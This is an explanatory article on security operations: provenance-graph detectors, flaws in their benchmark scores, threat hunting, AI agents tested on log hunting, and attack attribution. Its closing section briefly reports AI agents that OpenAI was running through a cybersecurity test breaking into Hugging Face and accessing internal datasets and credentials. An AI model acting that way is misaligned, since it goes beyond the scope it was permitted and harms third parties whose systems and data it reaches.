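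NoDoze first builds the graph around an alert and divides it into paths, which are chains of events that run through the alert. It then scores each path by how often its events have happened in the company before:

```
M(event)   = times this source did this to this destination
             ÷ times this source did this to any destination

Regularity = product, over all events in the path, of
             IN(source) × M(event) × OUT(destination)

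Anomaly    = 1 − regularity
```

IN and OUT range from 0 to 1. For a process, IN is the share of days on which it gained no new incoming edge, and OUT is the same share for outgoing edges. NoDoze counts an event at most once per computer per day, so an intruder can't easily make an event look normal by repeating it.

Suppose an alert fires whenever a command shell starts a file-copying tool. The counts below are invented, and IN and OUT are set to 1 for simplicity.

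| | Attack | Nightly backup |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Word starts the shell: 1 of 500, or 0.002 | The task scheduler starts the shell: 400 of 500, or 0.8 |
| Second event | The shell starts the copying tool: 800 of 1,000, or 0.8 | The same: 0.8 |
| Regularity | 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Anomaly | 0.998 | 0.36 |

The event that raised the alert is equally common in both cases, so only the first event distinguishes them. Longer paths multiply more fractions and would always look more suspicious, so NoDoze corrects for length.

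Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from five days of activity. Fifty came from staged attacks and malware, and the rest were false alarms. NoDoze consistently ranked the true alerts higher, and the researchers estimate that a cutoff score would remove 84% of the false alarms, leaving about 50. A company with only one true alert in the same period would still have about 50 false ones to check. The researchers also assumed that the underlying detector had caught every attack, since NoDoze only ranks existing alerts.

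### HOLMES: which stage of an attack is this?

Rare paths are not always malicious, so another approach is to look for the stages of an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes how HOLMES relates alerts to attack stages by correlating suspicious flows of information through the graph.

A simplified version for the payroll company might work like this:

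1. A program that arrived by email starts and contacts an unfamiliar address. The software marks it as a possible initial compromise.
2. That program, or one it started, reads saved passwords. The software marks credential theft.
3. A program on the same causal path logs in to a file server. The software marks lateral movement.
4. A program on that path sends a large amount of data out of the company. The software marks exfiltration and combines all four stages into one alert.

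The browser also reads its own saved passwords every day, but no causal path connects this activity to a suspicious email attachment, so it never gets past the second pattern. The weakness is that someone has to write the patterns in advance. As with the kill chain, an attacker who buys a password would skip the early stages. Tsegai and colleagues point out that systems with a fixed procedure can't decide to look for more evidence when a case is unclear, but some AI agents can.

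### KAIROS: what would normally happen next?

Learned detectors don't need attack patterns, because they build a baseline from a graph of activity that is supposed to contain no attacks. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2026) outlines how KAIROS does this. A neural network that considers earlier activity turns each edge into a list of numbers. A second network uses these numbers to give the edge an anomaly score, and KAIROS then decides whether a whole section of the graph is suspicious.

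Two related detectors, Orthrus and Velox, predict the type of each edge, such as "read", "write" or "start". If Word normally reads and writes documents, the network will predict "start" poorly when Word launches an unknown program, so that edge gets a high score. Each node receives the highest score among its edges. The detector raises an alert if a node's score exceeds the highest score from a separate period of harmless activity.

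Having more harmless activity in the earlier period tends to reduce false alarms later. If harmless scores follow the same distribution in both periods, a new harmless node has a 1 in (N + 1) chance of exceeding the highest of N earlier scores. With 10,000 earlier nodes and 100,000 new ones, the SOC should expect about ten false alarms.

### Scores on the DARPA data

Researchers usually test these detectors on data from Transparent Computing, a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams attacked monitored computers in an exercise, and DARPA published the logs. The 2018 release includes the CADETS and THEIA datasets.

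Published scores on these data are often close to perfect, but *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows that they can be misleading. The detector ThreaTrace has a precision of 0.938 on CADETS under its own scoring method, which gives credit for attack nodes up to two edges away from an alarm. Only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes that its own list marks as part of an attack, which is a precision of 0.007.

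Researchers also disagree about which nodes belong to the attack. ThreaTrace's list for CADETS has 12,852 nodes, whereas the Orthrus list has 46. The same output from another detector, MAGIC, has a precision of 0.944 when scored against the ThreaTrace list and below 0.001 when scored against the Orthrus list. Moon and colleagues don't say which list is right.

Some released code also uses the test labels to choose which version of a network to evaluate. Training produces several versions, and the code for Orthrus and Velox picks the one that does best on the test attacks. A SOC can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which activity is malicious. Moon and colleagues compared picking the version this way with using the last one. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks at least one node from each attack above the harmless ones.

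| Dataset | Detector | Version chosen using the test attacks | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 |

KAIROS scored 0.01 on CADETS and 0.23 on THEIA under similar conditions. On CADETS, an analyst would have had to check about the top 8,800 nodes, on average, to see at least one from every attack. These scores don't refute the original KAIROS results, because Moon and colleagues used another team's implementation and scored single nodes, while KAIROS normally evaluates periods of time.

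### Simple detectors that do as well

Bilot and colleagues (2025) compared eight systems and found that Velox, a lightweight design, could match or beat more complex ones on many DARPA datasets. Velox is supposed to use only the fixed attributes of each node, such as its name, but Moon and colleagues later found a bug that also gave it information about how many edges a node had. The corrected Velox remained competitive in some tests, but the original comparison can't show that a detector can rely on fixed attributes alone, without modeling the shape of the graph.

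*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tests an even simpler method, an allowlist that flags any process whose name or file path did not appear in the training data. The allowlist had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all four DARPA datasets tested. On THEIA it scored 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own graph model, Theseus, and 0.10 for Velox.

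On CADETS, Velox had a precision of 0.88 but an F1 score of 0.007, because it found very few of the attack processes. One correct alert may be enough to start an investigation, but the analyst would have to reconstruct almost the whole attack.

The allowlist did well largely because many of the staged attacks used programs with unfamiliar names. An attacker who relies on tools built into Windows would evade it. Graph models may do better with richer logs. THEIA records 87% of the descriptive details that the researchers looked for, such as command lines and file paths, compared with 24% for CADETS. With a lower alert threshold, Theseus reached an F1 score of 0.62 on THEIA, although the researchers found that threshold by trying several on the test data.

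### Results at a real company

Ordinary users are less predictable than those in the DARPA exercises. Xiao and colleagues collected logs from customers of two security services at a large technology company and tested five detectors, including KAIROS. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious node above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for random guessing.

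The first attack installed cryptocurrency-mining software on more than 2,000 cloud servers. On one of these servers, the detectors averaged 61%, and KAIROS scored 56%. The second attack stole information over a long period. The detectors averaged 57% on it, and KAIROS scored 48%. A detector called NodLink scored 92% and 94% because it closely examines text such as command lines, and the attacks contained unusual command lines. But it also raised 39,830 false alarms on the mining server in one day.

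Many of these alarms were repeats, because each run of a program creates a new node. NodLink's true and false alarms on that server involved only a few hundred distinct programs and other objects. Xiao and colleagues grouped similar processes so that an analyst could check one from each group, which cut the work by about two-thirds in another test.

The detectors also struggled when normal activity changed. On a computer whose user did something new every day, three of the five flagged more than 23% of harmless activity. The test covered only two attacks and a handful of computers, so it can't establish how these systems would perform elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that good scores on DARPA data are a poor guide to how many alarms a SOC would receive.

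### Storage costs and missing records

A graph requires far more data than a list of alerts. BackTracker's logging slowed a very busy test machine by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of compressed records a day. Hassan and colleagues collected a billion events in five days. At that rate, 90 days of events would take up about 3.6 terabytes if each event were 200 bytes.

Searching the graph also takes time. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) say in *Carbon Filter* that provenance-based methods can take more than a minute to inspect one alert. The supercomputing center described earlier had almost 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking. At a minute each, they would take about 230 hours of processing a day, so the center would need to run about ten searches at once.

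Deleting old records saves money but can remove the evidence of how an attack started. In the information theft that Xiao and colleagues studied, the intruder had arrived before logging began, so nobody could trace how they got in. The detectors also had to train on data that already contained the intruder's activity.

The chain also breaks at a computer without suitable logging. If the payroll file server keeps no such records, a trace from the clerk's computer can reach the server but can't show what the attacker did there. An attacker who gains control of a computer may also alter its logs, and most of these systems are built on the assumption that the records are intact.

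Some causes never pass through a monitored computer. If the payroll attacker had used the stolen password from their own laptop, a backward trace from the payroll file would end at a login from an outside address. Tuesday's password theft would be in a separate graph, because no monitored computer would have recorded the attacker carrying the password from one event to the other. An analyst could still connect the two graphs through the account name, but they would be inferring the link from a shared feature rather than following a recorded cause.

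### When an administrator and an intruder leave the same graph

NoDoze could tell the malware from the technician's tool because the two had different histories. Hassan and colleagues exclude attacks that imitate normal activity at every step, and assume that at least one event before or after a true alert is unusual.

An intruder with the right password may not leave such an event. Suppose the payroll company is moving its records to a new storage service. On Thursday evening, an administrator uses the company's remote access tool to connect to the clerk's computer, opens the payroll folder on the file server, copies the records and uploads them. An intruder who has taken over the administrator's computer could do exactly the same:

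| Recorded event | If the administrator did it | If an intruder did it |
|---|---|---|
| The remote access tool connects to the clerk's computer | Routine support | Use of a hijacked account |
| The tool reads the payroll files | Preparation for the move | Theft |
| The tool uploads the files to the storage service | Delivery to the new provider | Delivery to the intruder |

If the intruder uses the same storage service, the two graphs can have the same nodes and edges in the same order. Both would then get the same rarity score and the same attack stages. To tell them apart, an analyst could check whether the company had approved the move, ask the administrator, or find out who owns the storage account.

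Even after the analyst confirms a theft, the graph shows only which events led to which others, so it could still fit any of the payroll attacker's possible aims.

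## Threat hunting without an alert to start from

Triage, playbooks and backward traces all need a starting point, which is usually an alert. An intruder who behaves like an administrator may never set one off. Threat hunting is the search for an intruder based on a hypothesis rather than an alert. A tier 1 analyst judges a particular alert and is finished once it is closed or escalated, while a hunter has to decide what to look for, which records to search and when to give up.

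### A hunt for the payroll intruder

Suppose the payroll company's late-login rule exempts the clerks' accounts, and tier 1 has closed Tuesday's alert about saved passwords. The SOC then has no open alert about the theft. The following Monday, a hunter reads about a group that steals passwords from browsers and uses them to reach file servers.

| Hypothesis | What the logs should show | Query | Result |
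|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder is using a payroll employee's password | Logins to the payroll server when the employee is not working | Logins after 8 p.m. in the last 30 days, except at month-end | Three logins. Two employees remember theirs, but the third had gone home at six |
| The intruder is operating that clerk's computer remotely | A program with an outside connection at the time of the login | Network connections from that computer on Thursday evening | A remote access program that the IT department did not install |
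| The intruder controls other computers too | The same program, or another one that started in the same way | Unfamiliar programs started by Word on any computer in the last 30 days | Only the clerk's computer, but the file server keeps no record of its programs |

After the second result, the hunter reports the intrusion so that the company can contain it. The third result is harder to act on. The hunter could check the file server by hand, search older logs or look for a different kind of backdoor, but no search would prove that the intruder is gone. The hunter checks the server, finds nothing, and stops because the next search would take two days and seems unlikely to find anything.

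The hunter then turns the finding into a detection rule that raises an alert when a payroll account logs in to the server after 8 p.m. from a computer running an unapproved remote access program. The rule also applies to the clerks' accounts, so it closes the gap left by the exception.

Most hunts are harder to finish than this one, because they find nothing. Suppose the hunter had thought there was a 5% chance that such an intruder was present, and that the first query would find 70% of such intruders. If it finds none, the probability falls to

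0.05 × 0.3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) ≈ 1.6%

Repeating the query would not lower this further, because it would miss the same intruders again, but querying different records might. In practice, hunters rarely know the 70% figure, since it depends on which logs are missing and how the intruder behaves.

### Published methods and the Pyramid of Pain

The payroll hunt follows a loop from the Sqrrl Threat Hunting Reference Model of 2015. According to Splunk, a SIEM vendor, hunters in this loop create a hypothesis, investigate it, uncover new patterns of attacker behavior, and use them to improve automated detection. In 2018, the Dutch Payments Association, a group of financial institutions, published the TaHiTI method, which added threat intelligence and hunts that start from the data instead of a hypothesis.

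David Bianco, who helped create the Sqrrl model, presents its successor in Splunk's *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*. PEAK ("Prepare, Execute, and Act with Knowledge") covers hypothesis-driven, baseline and model-assisted hunts. In a baseline hunt, the hunter explores the data to learn what is normal. Fetterman's *Model-Assisted Threat Hunting (M-ATH) with the PEAK Framework* describes model-assisted hunts as using algorithms to help with unusual cases.

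PEAK puts more weight on planning. Splunk's *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework* gives the example of DNS tunneling, in which an attacker hides data in the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. The hunter collects DNS logs from the finance department's machines, searches them for unusually large queries and rare record types, and studies the traces that known tunneling tools leave.

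Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, from 2013, helps hunters choose what to search for. It ranks the traces of an attack by how much trouble the attacker would have changing them. From bottom to top, the levels are file hashes (which work like fingerprints), IP addresses, domain names, other traces on networks and computers, the attacker's tools, and the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures. Cisco recommends that hunters aim for the top, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains that detection higher up causes the attacker more trouble.

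In the payroll case, a search for the remote access program's hash would fail if the attacker changed a single byte of the file, but a search for logins by absent employees would still work. However, administrators often share the behavior near the top of the pyramid, so the hunter may have more innocent results to rule out.

### What a time limit changes

A hunt can become much more like a bounded component if someone plans it narrowly:

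| Test | Open-ended hunt | Two-day hunt for DNS tunneling in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | No. The hunter chooses and revises the hypothesis | Yes. Look for one technique |
| Limited information | Partly. The hunter may ask for more records | Yes. Thirty days of lookup records from named machines |
| Limited authority | Usually. The hunter searches and reports | Yes. The same |
| Fixed stopping point | No | Yes. Stop after two days |

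The narrow hunt still requires some judgment, because the hunter has to choose the queries and decide which lookups are suspicious. Most of the open-ended work falls to whoever chose the technique, the machines and the time limit. That person needs an idea of which attackers might target the company and how.

The company is also less likely to find something unexpected. The payroll attacker uploaded the files to an ordinary storage service, so a hunt for DNS tunneling would find nothing. A hunter who noticed the late login could report it but would have no time to pursue it. The company can reduce this loss by keeping a list of such leads for later hunts, but somebody then has to decide which ones to pursue.

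The Sqrrl loop limits the hunter's work in a different way, by automating repeat searches. Each successful hunt can produce a rule that covers only what the hunter already understands. Software runs that rule from then on, so the hunter can look for something else.

### AI agents that search raw logs

Many security benchmarks for AI leave out the decisions that make hunting difficult. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticizes one multiple-choice test for never requiring a model to find log sources or decide when to stop, escalate or change course.

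*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) set a harder test. It gave each agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of the malicious events, without guiding questions. The attacks came from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times shifted and the names disguised. An agent could query the database repeatedly and flag the events it considered malicious.

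The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events under every ATT&CK tactic. Claude reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it for none.

Press coverage in MSSP Alert gave Claude a much higher score, an average of 46%, and Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) said 11 models were tested. The 46% is an average across tactics, so each tactic counts equally, however many events it includes. Suppose an attack produces 960 events under one tactic and 10 under each of four others. An agent that finds only the 40 events in the smaller groups has found 4% of all events but averages 80% across the five tactics.

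Neither figure shows how often a model would have noticed the attack at all, which might take only one correct flag. The answer key also comes from Sigma rules, so ordinary software running those rules should find most of the same events. The test shows that the models hunted badly, but not whether a good hunter would find attacks that rules miss. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* mentions that the agents received a threat briefing, so they had some idea of what to look for. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for threat hunting and benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate.

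These models are no longer among the best, and newer ones have done well on a related task. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three unverified leads, only one of which came from the attack. An attack action counted as found if the records an agent retrieved were enough to establish it. This often takes two records, such as one giving the ID of the process that created a file and another linking that ID to a program. With full logs, GPT-6-Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions that the logs could establish. The queries that came with the leads would have covered only 16.4%, so most of the coverage came from the agent's own searches.

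The average for 11 models across seven sets of logging conditions was 44.3%, and the evidence cited in their final reports was sufficient for only 25.0%. One agent without network logs searched for web records that were not available. It never found the record of which program had created a malicious web page, although the remaining logs contained it. The main tests used ten attacks, with logs that software generated from published reports, so logs from a real network could be messier. The scores can't be compared directly with the 3.8%, because these agents had a real lead and the researchers counted actions instead of events.

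Agents still tend to follow only the leads they are given. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten hacked cloud computers and the alerts from a security product. By design, 60% to 70% of the actions in the attacks raised no alert. The agents reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but rarely searched the rest of the disk unprompted. No model found and planned fixes for all the problems on any of the computers.

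Models do much better when someone supplies the questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points on a public set of investigation questions, though models could answer some of them without seeing the logs. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the pattern suggests that deciding what to ask is much of the difficulty.

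### CyberTeam: a fixed sequence of steps

Dividing threat hunting into standard steps might help if open-ended searching is the problem. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* with a benchmark called CyberTeam. It has 30 tasks, from identifying malware to recommending a response, and nine modules for operations such as extracting names, retrieving documents and summarizing text. The language model chooses which tasks to perform at each stage, and each task comes with its own set of modules.

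The researchers compared this sequence with three kinds of prompting they call open-ended: giving the model worked examples, asking it to reason step by step, and asking it to explore several lines of reasoning. The table shows GPT-5.1's scores out of 100 on the five response tasks.

| Task | Best open-ended method | Standard sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a playbook | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| Adjust security controls | 86.9 | 91.0 |
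| Write a patch | 77.6 | 88.7 |
| Suggest a patching tool | 91.4 | 98.2 |
| Find relevant security advisories | 85.5 | 93.6 |

The sequence helped most on complex tasks. It raised GPT-5.1's score by more than 20 points when the model had to reconstruct the order of events in an attack. The gains were smaller on self-contained tasks, such as recognizing that an attacker had obtained extra permissions.

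Part of the advantage may come from better information. In one example, the retrieval module found a recent government advisory on LockBit ransomware, while the step-by-step prompt produced only generic advice. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same documents.

The tasks were also less open-ended than hunting, since "open-ended" described only the prompts. Each task had a defined answer, and the inputs were written threat reports and vulnerability records, in which somebody had already found and described the threat. No model had to search raw logs, consider that there might be no attack, or decide when to stop. The results support dividing up the analysis of a known threat, but they don't show that a fixed sequence would have found the payroll intruder.

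### Turning a report or an exploit into a search

Software can do much of a hunt if someone else has already described the attack. *Poirot* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2019) turns a threat report into a small graph and looks for a similar pattern in a provenance graph. If the report describes malware that writes a file and contacts an outside server, the small graph has nodes for the malware, the file and the server, and edges for the writing and the contact. The small graph can leave names unspecified, so the search can still work if the attacker renames the file.

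Poirot allows inexact matches. One edge in the report's graph can correspond to a chain of several events in the logs, because an attacker might add extra steps. Poirot scores each flow of influence in the report by how many separate programs the attacker would have had to compromise to produce it. A flow scores 1 if it needs one compromise, 1/2 if it needs two, and 1/3 if it needs three. Missing flows and those that need more than three score 0. Poirot averages these scores and reports a match if the result is 1/3 or above. If a report on the payroll group described four flows, and the logs contained three of them with one compromise each, the overall score would be 0.75.

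Poirot found all ten attacks in a DARPA exercise, taking from less than a second to about 21 minutes for each. It also found seven real malware families from public reports, though in four cases the researchers ran a different version from the one in the report. Three tools that look for separate indicators, such as hashes and file names, all missed one of the families, DustySky. On attack-free logs covering a total of more than seven months, Poirot's highest score was 0.16.

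These results depend on a good description of the attack. In the DARPA test, the graphs came from the same descriptions the attackers followed. The researchers also used the test scores to confirm their threshold, so the gap between attacks and harmless activity might be smaller elsewhere. They consider it important for an expert to refine each graph by hand, because automatic extraction can introduce errors.

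Language models now do some of this translation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that extracts attack techniques from the text and images of cloud threat reports and drafts detection rules, with 92% precision and 98% recall. The survey also describes ProvSEEK, which combines a store of threat knowledge with provenance graphs.

Reports often come too late for a newly disclosed flaw. Shoaib and colleagues examined 45 flaws, 37 of which eventually received a published detection rule. For 33 of these, exploit code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. Their system, Encore, analyzes the exploit code without running it and infers which traces it would leave in the target's logs. For example, Encore turns a line of code that sends a web request into a search for that request in the web server's log.

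Encore's rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. The rules for only 12 flaws matched evidence of the exploit itself, such as a command hidden in the request, and those rules raised no alerts on 27,081 harmless requests. The other rules match requests to the vulnerable part of a website. Ordinary visitors may also make those requests, so the matches are leads for a hunter to check.

Encore would have nothing to work from in the payroll case, because the attacker tricked a clerk into opening a file instead of exploiting a software flaw. Poirot might find the intrusion, but only if an earlier victim had published a report on the same group's methods.

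## Threat intelligence and judgments about who is attacking and why

A report from an earlier victim could have led a hunter to the payroll intruder. Such reports are one form of threat intelligence, which ranges from lists of malicious addresses to assessments of what a foreign government is planning. Practitioners commonly sort it into four levels:

| Level | Example from the payroll case | Who uses it | What they do with it |
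|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The address that received the stolen password | The SIEM or firewall | Search the logs for it and block it |
| Tactical | The group steals saved passwords and uses them to reach file servers | Detection engineers and hunters | Write rules and plan hunts |
| Operational | The group is currently emailing payroll clerks at mid-sized companies | SOC managers | Warn the clerks and watch their accounts |
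| Strategic | The group is moving from selling personal data to diverting salaries | Executives | Require a second approval for changes of bank account |

A bounded component can match an address against a list. The strategic entry is an integrated judgment, because somebody had to compare many thefts and conclude that the group's aim had changed.

### Coverage and timeliness of commercial feeds

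Companies can buy technical intelligence as a feed, a regularly updated list of indicators such as addresses and file hashes. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap, either with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for the 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. The shared indicators appeared in one vendor's feed about a month after the other's, on average.

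Low overlap between vendors' indicator lists suggests that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. If two vendors drew their indicators at random from the same pool, and 4% of the second vendor's list also appeared in the first's, the first vendor would cover about 4% of the pool. Real vendors don't sample at random, because their customers are in different industries and countries, so their coverage could be higher than this estimate.

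The payroll attack took three days, so an indicator that arrived a month later could not have blocked it, though the SOC could still have searched its old logs for it. The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. These professionals seemed less concerned about coverage than about saving analysts' time.

### The Diamond Model

A list of addresses doesn't show who used each address, or against whom. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, describe each step of an attack as an event with four core features. An adversary uses a capability, such as malware or a stolen password, over some infrastructure against a victim. Each feature has its own confidence value:

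```
Event = (adversary,      confidence)
        (capability,     confidence)
        (infrastructure, confidence)
        (victim,         confidence)
        plus time, phase, result and other details
```

For the Thursday login, the capability is the stolen password and the victim is the file server. The clerk's computer, which was the victim on Tuesday, is now part of the attacker's infrastructure. The adversary field is empty, which Caltagirone and colleagues expect for most new events.

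The model helps analysts fill such gaps by pivoting, or moving from a known feature to an unknown one. An analyst could ask an intelligence provider who else had contacted the address that received the password. If another victim lost its salary payments a week after a similar theft, the payroll company would have evidence about the attacker's aim. Analysts then join events into threads and collect similar threads into activity groups. A named hacking group often begins as one of these activity groups, before anyone knows who its members are.

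Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. In the payroll case, the operator could be a hired hacker with no interest in the employee whose address the customer wants. They say intent should strongly inform the response, but they include it in an extension of the model, not its core features.

The confidence values are deliberately undefined, so one analyst's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. Critics consider the notation a weakness, and Rid and Buchanan (2014) warn in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that the model's mathematics may suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

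### Attribution in layers

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what the malware does. Operational analysts combine this with other information to develop competing hypotheses about the attack and the attacker's profile. At the strategic layer, senior analysts and leaders judge who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow with each layer, because logs can show how an intruder entered but "exploit code rarely reveals motivation".

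Evidence from outside the network becomes more important at the higher layers. In the Moonlight Maze campaign, discovered in 1998, intruders copied files from the US Defense Department, NASA and other organizations. Investigators started with the digital traces, then added sources that a company's SOC does not have: intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial or satellite images that might show new communications equipment at suspected buildings. This let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

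Attribution is divided among specialists, like the rest of SOC work, but each specialist's findings can change another's. A political event may lead technical analysts to re-examine the code, and a new detail in the code may overturn a hypothesis about the sponsor. All the analysts Rid and Buchanan consulted distrusted linear checklists, and Rid and Buchanan conclude that no technical routine can fully automate attribution. Their conclusion rests on interviews and published cases from before modern language models, so it is better evidence of how experts worked than of what software can do now.

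Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* noted that states had become better at attribution and had attributed much of the significant activity. Public evidence can still be thin. No group claimed responsibility for a 2026 wave of attacks on American water systems. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* quotes an anonymous expert who said that intelligence linked them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but readers cannot check this.

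### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

Many clues to an attacker's identity are easy to fake. Rid and Buchanan give the examples of working hours and the language settings on the computer where someone wrote the malware.

The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the Wi-Fi and official website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony in February 2018. Researchers found similarities to the tools of several countries' hackers, and one clue pointed strongly to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden header in each program they build that records the tools used. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware.

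Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed older tools than the ones used to build the program, so somebody had probably copied it from Lazarus to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks, including this one.

A matching header is strong evidence only if an impostor would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose 90% of Lazarus programs have this header, and an impostor trying to frame Lazarus would copy it 90% of the time. The match then doesn't help distinguish Lazarus from the impostor. Software that compared only the headers would have reported a perfect match. The Kaspersky researchers found the forgery because they also considered that someone might have planted the header for them to find.

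### Language models and conflicting reports

Language models can make similar mistakes when they read threat reports. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how models overgeneralize from details that appear together but have no causal link. If a report on the payroll theft mentions Lazarus for comparison, a model might name Lazarus as the culprit. Attackers can exploit this tendency by reusing another group's indicators.

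The paper recommends labeling the role of each name in a report, such as operator, infrastructure owner or victim, and giving less weight to names mentioned only in passing. A separate component could do this narrow task. It would help with the Lazarus example but not with a forged header, because the header is part of the malware itself.

Models also perform worse when sources contradict each other. One database might list an address as malicious in March, and another might list it as harmless in June because it has a new owner. Both listings can be right, so a model that picks one could draw the wrong conclusion about an attack in April.

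*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports. The models performed poorly on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Worked examples and extra training helped only partly. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. Overconfidence would be particularly harmful in attribution, where leaders need to know how much they can rely on a judgment.

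### Volt Typhoon: an aim inferred from targets

An attacker's choice of targets can be harder to fake than a header. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies, describes break-ins by the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, whose known victims were mostly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The US agencies judged "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war.

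The agencies had investigated several victims and found that the intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They did little there except explore and steal fresh credentials. In one case, they probably copied the main password database from three servers over four years. They also sought access to operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

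Here is a rough comparison of how well three possible aims explain this evidence:

| Evidence | Espionage | Preparation for disruption | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of hidden access | Expected | Expected | Unlikely, since criminals usually want money soon |
| Some victims are small organizations | Hard to explain, unless they lead to larger ones | Expected if they provide critical services | Plausible |
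| Intruders mainly take credentials and network information | Hard to explain over several years | Expected | Plausible at first, but not for years |
| Intruders seek access to control systems | Possible, to learn how they work | Expected | Possible |

The long stay by itself rules out very little. The inference depends mostly on the second and third rows, and it is much stronger when the same pattern appears at many victims. A single water utility would see only an intruder who stole passwords and then did almost nothing.

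One of the victims was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. According to the security vendor Dragos, which helped the utility respond, the intruders wanted data on its operational technology. Such data would help someone plan a disruption, but collecting it is also a form of espionage. Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, therefore went a little too far when he told CBS News that hacking the utility offered no economic advantage or foreign intelligence, so the access could be useful only in a crisis or conflict.

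OODA Loop's *The Geopolitics of Cyber Espionage Goes Far Beyond Sensitive Information Theft* says the group's hidden access is consistent with both espionage and preparation for later attacks, and calls the public attribution evidence from Microsoft and Google light. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center went further in *Volt Typhoon* (2024), arguing that the evidence pointed more toward a ransomware group and that US agencies had invented the story to get bigger budgets. However, ransomware does not explain well why the group stayed nearly silent for five years.

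Chinese officials later appeared to contradict this account. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a secret meeting in December 2024. Unnamed sources said the Chinese delegation had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the Americans present took them as an admission. If the report is accurate, it supports both the attribution to China and the connection to a possible conflict.

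Preparation does not mean that China has decided to attack. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) note in *A Tale of Two Typhoons* that the US accused Russia in 2018 of penetrating similar systems, but Russia does not appear to have used that access for disruptive attacks on the US, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### When the aim changes the response

Lonergan and Poznansky compare Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spied on Americans through telecommunications companies. Both used tools already on their victims' systems. Salt Typhoon had already obtained valuable information, so a threat of retaliation could not prevent that loss, and China probably values such spying too much to give it up. Lonergan and Poznansky recommend removing the intruders, strengthening defenses and improving counterintelligence. The harm from Volt Typhoon has not happened yet, so the US still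 has time to deter it, mainly by deterring a war with China, and to make essential services more resilient.

The intruder's aim also matters to an individual utility. If the intruder is a spy, the utility should find out which documents were taken and who could use them. If the intruder is preparing sabotage, it is more urgent to separate the control systems from the office network and practice running the pumps by hand.

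### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sometimes an intruder's aim fits none of the usual categories. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoy activity. It could tell that autonomous agents were responsible but could not identify which model they used.

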